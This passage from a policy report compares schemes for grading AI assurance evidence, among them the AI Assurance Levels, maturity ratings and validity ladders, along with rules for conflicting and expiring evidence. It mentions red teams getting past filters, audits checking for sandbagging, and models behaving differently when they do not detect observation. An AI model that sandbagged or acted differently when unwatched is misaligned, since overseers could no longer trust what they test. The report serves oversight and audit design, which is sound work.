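Barrett and colleagues used this approach in their review of DeepMind's case, which took six people about four person-months. They asked whether each result would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false, and graded the evidence on a five-point verbal scale. They gave no numerical estimates in the main text because these would be highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The stealth tests gave "moderate" support to the claim that the model did badly on those tasks, but only "weak" support to the claim that it lacked dangerous stealth in real use. The two members who weighed the evidence found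 that the exercise helped them understand it, though the results weren't directly useful.

Verbal grades can also hide disagreement, since two reviewers may mean different things by "moderate". But a written doubt gives a regulator something to investigate, which "87% confidence" doesn't. For the pathogen claim, the best approach would probably be to grade each part separately, not let a high grade on one part offset a low grade on another, and publish the unresolved doubts. Rough numbers would still help a regulator see which part most needs better evidence.

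### When evidence conflicts

Suppose one red team reports that it couldn't get past the filter, and another says it did so in an afternoon. A regulator could apply these rules:

1. Check that both results concern the same claim, version and settings.
2. Investigate every credible report of a failure, even if nobody has reproduced it.
3. If an independent team reproduces the failure, let it override all earlier passes on that part of the claim.
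4. If a doubt only undercuts a piece of evidence, discard that piece and judge the claim on the rest.
5. Keep the failure on record until outsiders have tested the fix.

The third rule has a precedent in the British nuclear industry. According to Littlewood and Wright, a failure in testing there would be unacceptable whatever the statistics implied. Requiring someone to reproduce the failure guards against false alarms. Graydon and Holloway point out that a test can fail because the testers misread a requirement or made a mistake. The rule would be too strict for a claim about ordinary error rates, but it suits the pathogen claim because someone misusing the system can repeat an attack that works.

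The PIP breast implant case shows why the second rule is necessary. Surgeons' complaints about ruptures didn't count as reproduced failures, so the third rule alone would have left the certificate in place.

The fifth rule would have applied to GPT-5.5. AISI had broken the model's cybersecurity safeguards but couldn't verify their final version, so a regulator should have recorded that part of the claim as unresolved.

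The fourth rule applies if a signing key is stolen. The theft would make the chip's reports nearly worthless, but it wouldn't show that the company had swapped its model. The regulator would have to rely on deployment records until it had a new attestation.

### When evidence expires

Brundage and colleagues would have audit findings lapse automatically when the conditions they depend on fail, and would combine regular reviews of slow-changing matters, such as governance, with extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents. For the pathogen claim, the conditions might be:

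| Part of the claim | What should end the evidence |
|---|---|
| The tested model is the deployed one | A change to the model, or a stolen signing key |
| The safeguard is on | A change to the filter's settings or the software around it |
| It resists capable misusers | A change to the model, filter or tools; a new kind of attack; a fixed time limit |
| Staff follow the release procedure | A new procedure, a known breach, or a year since the last audit |
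| The company would notice failures | A change to the monitoring, or much heavier use |

The time limit matters because attackers keep learning even if the company changes nothing. Clymer and colleagues have the developer continue red-teaming after release and forecast the risk a month ahead, because they assume the developer needs up to a month to respond. The month is a placeholder, so a company that needs three months to repair a filter would have to forecast three months ahead.

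Expiry rules would defeat their purpose if applied strictly. The hypothetical developer in the same safety case updates its filters every 24 hours to block new attacks. If every update cancelled the red-team results, the developer would never have valid evidence and might update less often. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) allows no transfer of evidence between deployments, which is safe but probably impractical when filters change daily.

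A regulator could agree in advance on small changes that the developer may make if the system passes a short repeat test that includes every attack that worked before. A larger change, such as a new model or tool, would cancel the results for the parts it affects. Old failures would carry over to the new version until someone retested them, so a developer couldn't erase a bad result just by releasing an update.

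Developers can predict some changes when they write a safety case. Barrett and colleagues note that DeepMind's argument relied on a model lacking abilities, such as awareness of its own situation, that developers are deliberately improving. They recommend that a safety case state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. For the pathogen claim, this could be novices doing much better in a test with the unfiltered model than with the previous version. The filter would then be protecting against a more dangerous model, and the old estimate of acceptable risk would no longer apply.

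## Scales proposed for AI assurance

Researchers have proposed several scales that would give regulators and buyers a grade for AI assurance. The most detailed one grades how deeply auditors have examined a company. Others grade how well an organisation built its system, how rigorously it was tested for bias, or how much of the checking is automated. Because the scales measure different things, a buyer can't interpret a grade such as "level 3" without knowing which scale it comes from.

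Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors proposed the AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, in January 2026. The name can be confused with an existing grade for the security of login methods, also called "AAL". Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, launched a nonprofit, AVERI, at the same time to promote audits of AI companies. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as mainly a think tank, though it plans some pilot audits. The Decoder reports that its funders include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, which has its own certification for AI agents and would benefit if audits became routine.

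### The four AI Assurance Levels

Each level includes the access that auditors get at the levels below it:

| Level | Duration | Access added | Main methods | Rough cost | Achievable, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; its visible reasoning; a few internal documents | Private capability tests, limited red-teaming, interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
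| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to important systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions and computing use | Repeating some of the company's own tests, extensive red-teaming, checks for sandbagging, interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; all relevant staff and internal messages | Continuous monitoring, study of models' internals, review of major decisions as they happen | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
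| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; buildings at short notice | Hardware attestation, destructive tests of sample chips, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain, and every date after the first depended on new investment. They also describe what each level can and can't detect:

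| Level | Can detect | Can't detect | Who audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that need skilled prompting; gaps between documents and practice; concealment | One organisation or a small team |
| AAL-2 | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | Accredited organisations that don't depend too heavily on one client |
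| AAL-3 | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; compromised chips | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company |
| AAL-4 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in long-used cryptography | Several teams, probably with government involvement |

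Suppose a company secretly trains a model without safeguards. At AAL-1, auditors would largely accept the company's word that it had disclosed all its training. At AAL-2, they would check a sample of computing records, but would miss the secret run if it fell outside the sample or the company had falsified the records. At AAL-3, they would account for all the company's major computing use, so they would probably find a large run unless someone had tampered with their monitoring. At AAL-4, they would assume the company might tamper with the monitoring, and would check the chips, visit the buildings and pay employees who reported it.

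### What a higher level adds

The levels mainly grade auditors' access and the audit's resistance to deception. Hardware attestation appears only at AAL-4, where auditors expect a determined attempt to cheat. Formal verification also enters at that level, but it applies to the tools that record what the company does, not to the AI models. So Brundage and colleagues do not claim that a proof about a model is stronger evidence than a red-team test of it. They are right to combine attestation with inspections, because there are known physical attacks on trusted hardware.

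How much a clean audit should reassure a regulator depends on whether the regulator fears mistakes or fraud. The detection rates in this example are invented, and it assumes that a company without a problem always gets a clean result:

| Level | Chance of finding an honest mistake | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Chance of finding a concealed problem | Likelihood ratio of a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
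| AAL-1 | 40% | 1.7 | 5% | 1.05 |
| AAL-2 | 80% | 5 | 20% | 1.25 |
| AAL-3 | 95% | 20 | 80% | 5 |
| AAL-4 | 98% | 50 | 95% | 20 |

On these figures, a clean AAL-2 audit is good evidence that the company hasn't been careless but poor evidence that it isn't hiding anything. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest higher assurance levels where companies have strong incentives to cut corners. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

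A level doesn't specify a claim, however. The sample conclusions that Brundage and colleagues give are about four different things:

- **AAL-1:** the auditors found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks.
- **AAL-2:** the company's own test results were reproducible, and it followed its release procedure.
- **AAL-3:** the company has done no undisclosed training above an agreed size.
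- **AAL-4:** the company has kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning models for dangerous abilities.

Only the AAL-1 conclusion is directly about what a released system will do for an attacker. The AAL-4 conclusion could be true of a company whose public chatbot readily helps with cyberattacks. A real AAL-4 audit would examine the chatbot as well, but a reader who sees only the label can't tell what the auditors concluded about it. The claim should appear beside the grade, as with the Common Criteria.

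### Scope, expertise and disagreement

Brundage proposes to address narrow audits by examining whole companies, and he also argues for this in an interview in *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). From AAL-3 upwards, an audit covers everything the company does unless there is a reason to exclude it, which is much better protection than Common Criteria buyers had. But an AAL-1 audit covers one system, so a company could submit its safest product. AAL-2 requires "one or more" systems and the company's broader practices, which still leaves the company some choice over which systems are audited.

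Full access is less useful if nobody at the company understands what the auditors are looking at. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that none of the schemes it reviews, including the AALs, would audit what the people involved understand. This gap will matter more as AI does more of the research. If an AI agent designed a safeguard, the engineer responsible for it might give auditors a sincere but wrong explanation of how it works.

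The auditors need expertise too. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone who could do each development job it audits. At the higher levels, a lead auditor can bring in specialists, but this works only if enough of them are available.

Chiodo also wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed, which the continuous monitoring at AAL-3 could make possible. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. His objection is a good reason to keep testing models before release, even at companies with excellent monitoring.

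The AALs handle expiry better than disagreement. From AAL-3, a material change automatically downgrades a certificate. Brundage and colleagues also want a fair way to arbitrate disputes between an auditor and a company. In Desai's example of such a dispute, an evaluator finds a serious vulnerability and the developer pushes to narrow the scope. But the descriptions of the levels include no rule for cases where two audit teams reach opposite conclusions, which is a notable gap at AAL-4 because that level relies on several independent teams.

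### The levels that real audits have reached

When Brundage and colleagues published the levels, The Decoder described AAL-1 as roughly the current state of outside testing. METR's study of four companies' internal agents went further in some respects but lasted only a month. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report took longer but included only one independent staff interview. None of METR's reviews clearly meets all the conditions for AAL-2, so the forecast of early to mid-2026 for that level looks too optimistic.

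METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face had unusually deep access to one incident. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments. METR spent about $400,000 using AI to analyse them. This amount, for a single incident, is already within the estimated cost of a whole AAL-1 audit, which suggests the estimates for higher levels could be too low, although AI may also make audits cheaper.

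The investigation also depended on OpenAI in a way the levels don't cover. METR had to ask OpenAI repeatedly for permission to process more text, and the limit eventually rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. If OpenAI had refused, METR would have had access to the evidence but not enough time to read it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have enough computing power, but a regulator using the levels should check that the audited company can't limit it.

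### Whether anyone has adopted the levels

None of the American state laws, the EU rules or the voluntary accords uses the AALs, and no frontier developer appears to have committed publicly to a particular level. Fortune (2026) reported when AVERI launched that some people read the EU's AI Act as implying a need for independent auditors, but the Act allows self-assessment for most high-risk uses. The levels have had some informal use. RockCyber, a consultancy, advises buyers to use them as a vocabulary for grading what AI vendors provide, and to consider independence and depth of access instead of page count.

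The levels could help Illinois, whose law requires an annual audit but doesn't specify how thorough it must be. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* suggests that the state's emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. AAL-1 would be a poor fit because an Illinois auditor has to decide whether a developer complied with its framework in practice, and AAL-1 can't detect gaps between documents and practice. AAL-2 is the lowest level that could support that conclusion. At $1 million, it would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue about 0.2% of that revenue.

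Without such guidance, a developer has reasons to choose a shallow audit. Cooley warns companies that audit reports could guide regulators and serve as evidence in lawsuits. A deeper audit finds more problems, so a company that pays for AAL-2 could look worse than a competitor that chose AAL-1.

If Virginia passes a law on licensing independent AI auditors, it could also require them to state the AAL of each audit. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, legislators there have asked a state commission to recommend how to license these auditors, and they could consider a bill in early 2027.

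### A rating for how well people built a system

The AALs are designed for a few very large developers. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for more ordinary systems, such as a program that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. An outside assessor identifies who is responsible for each stage of the system's life, from deciding whether it is worth building to monitoring it in use. The assessor interviews people in each role, including users and affected communities, and examines data, models and test results. The assessor then uses a "maturity matrix" to compare the organisation's work and its results with good practice.

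The method uses four grades, and low ratings on individual items pull down the overall rating. This makes a long list of minor strengths less likely to obscure a serious weakness. If the housing program had excellent documentation but often rejected eligible disabled applicants by mistake, it should still get a low grade.

A high rating mostly describes the quality of the system and the work behind it, not the strength of the evidence. Two systems could get the same top grade even though one assessor reran the tests and the other relied mainly on interviews. A buyer would need a second grade, for the evidence, to tell them apart. The two schemes also use "assurance" differently. Kim and colleagues use it for a continuing effort to improve a system and "audit" for a narrower check of its results, while Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for examining both.

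Kim and colleagues tried their method on the housing program and on a tool that labels business documents at a large private company, and interviewed six experts. They found early evidence that the method is usable in different organisations and identifies problems specific to each system. But the researchers were testing their own method, and the experts judged how useful it seemed without applying it. Having two separate teams rate the same system would show whether the grade depends on who awards it.

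### Separate ladders for two kinds of validity

Maghool and Ceravolo, whose *The Gold in Bias* pointed out that there was no framework for classifying evidence about AI, propose two scales, one for internal validity and one for external validity. Internal validity is the extent to which a model behaves as it does because of its intended design and not for some accidental reason. A program that identifies pneumonia by detecting which machine took the sickest patients' X-rays has poor internal validity, even if its answers are usually right. External validity is the extent to which a model's performance carries over to new people and conditions.

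The ladders cover 16 verification methods, from basic performance measures to continuous monitoring of a system in use. Maghool and Ceravolo link each method to the types of bias it can detect and the kind of validity it supports. They also insist that bias has no meaning until someone chooses a goal or standard to measure it against. An assessor therefore has to define the claim before grading the evidence, and neither the AALs nor the Common Criteria levels guarantee that this happens.

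An overall score can mislead even when every individual result is correct. In this invented example, a company tests two versions of a customer-service model on different mixtures of questions:

| Version | Correct in English | Correct in Hindi | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 190 of 200 (95%) | 560 of 800 (70%) | 75% |
| New | 720 of 800 (90%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 84% |

The new version is worse in both languages but scores higher overall because more of its questions were in English. Maghool and Ceravolo cite this effect, Simpson's paradox, to show that the choice of groups can determine the result. A regulator that accepted only the overall score would approve a model that had got worse in both languages.

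Keeping the ladders separate prevents strong internal validity from hiding weak external validity. But continuous monitoring is an awkward choice for the top rung, because nobody can monitor real use before release. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would have to settle for lower-ranking evidence. Neither kind of validity covers the possibility that a developer invented its results, which the higher AALs are mainly meant to address. The two schemes could therefore work well together, with the ladders used to grade a test's design and an AAL used to grade the auditors' ability to check that the test happened.

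### Scales that reward a favoured approach

People who design a scale can place their own approach near the top. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) grades assurance frameworks from 0 to 5. Frameworks that rely on static documents, such as PDF forms, get level 1. Level 4, the recommended benchmark, requires continuous streams of evidence and automatic checks. It is called "Posture-Ready", after the paper's own approach.

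The scale would rank a framework built on careful written audits below one that automatically collected superficial test scores every hour, although automation does help keep evidence up to date. The scale has one good rule against empty promises. A framework gets no credit for telling organisations to keep a list of risks unless it also supplies a means of doing so, such as a template.

Companies that sell assurance products have a financial reason to design scales that rank their own evidence highest. Secure Computing did something similar when it boasted about its EAL4+ certificate. Buyers should ask whether an independent expert would have put the levels in the same order.

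Some scales grade companies instead of evidence. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* describes an index for which seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The grades record the experts' opinions of each company's safety work, but not how strong the evidence for those opinions is. Much of that evidence came from the companies.

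| Scale | What a high grade means | Could a narrow scope earn it? | Does it expire? | What happens when results conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Levels | Auditors looked deeply and would be hard to deceive | Yes at AAL-1; less easily at AAL-2; hardly at AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Yes, automatically from AAL-3 | Arbitration between auditor and company; no rule for rival audit teams |
| Kim and colleagues' rating | The organisation followed good practice and got good results | Less easily, because it covers the system's whole life | Assessors can repeat it at any stage | Low ratings pull down the whole |
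| *The Gold in Bias* | Someone tested rigorously for bias | Yes, if the developer reports only one ladder | The top methods monitor continuously | Internal and external validity stay separate |
| *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* | The framework supports automatic checks | Yes, because automatic checks can be narrow | Evidence updates continuously at level 4 | Not applicable, because it grades frameworks |
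| AI Safety Index | Experts thought well of the company | Less easily, because it has 37 indicators | Covers evidence up to 3 June 2026 | Averages the experts' grades |

### Whether higher grades predict fewer failures

No one has shown that systems or companies with higher grades on any of these scales later have fewer failures. Nobody could have shown this for AAL-3 and AAL-4, because Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible when they proposed them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on the widely accepted premise that better processes lead to better systems, and that testing it properly would take long studies in several fields. Certifiers of aircraft software have relied on a similar premise for decades.

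The tests behind a grade may also be poor measures. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. If a cyberattack test mostly measures how well a model follows instructions, even an auditor with two years and full access to its weights could reach the wrong conclusion.

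The Gujarat researchers could compare hundreds of factories, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and serious failures are rare. It would be more practical to test whole audits with planted problems, as a regulator could do with red teams. If a developer planted 20 problems in copies of its systems and records, and an AAL-1 team found 5 while a separate AAL-2 team found 15, a clean result would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 at AAL-1 and 4 at AAL-2 for problems of that kind. Twenty problems would be barely enough to distinguish detection rates this far apart.

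AVERI's planned pilots would be a good opportunity to try this. Testing resistance to deception would be harder, because some of the company's staff would have to give the auditors false records, with the regulator's permission and without the auditors knowing which ones were false.
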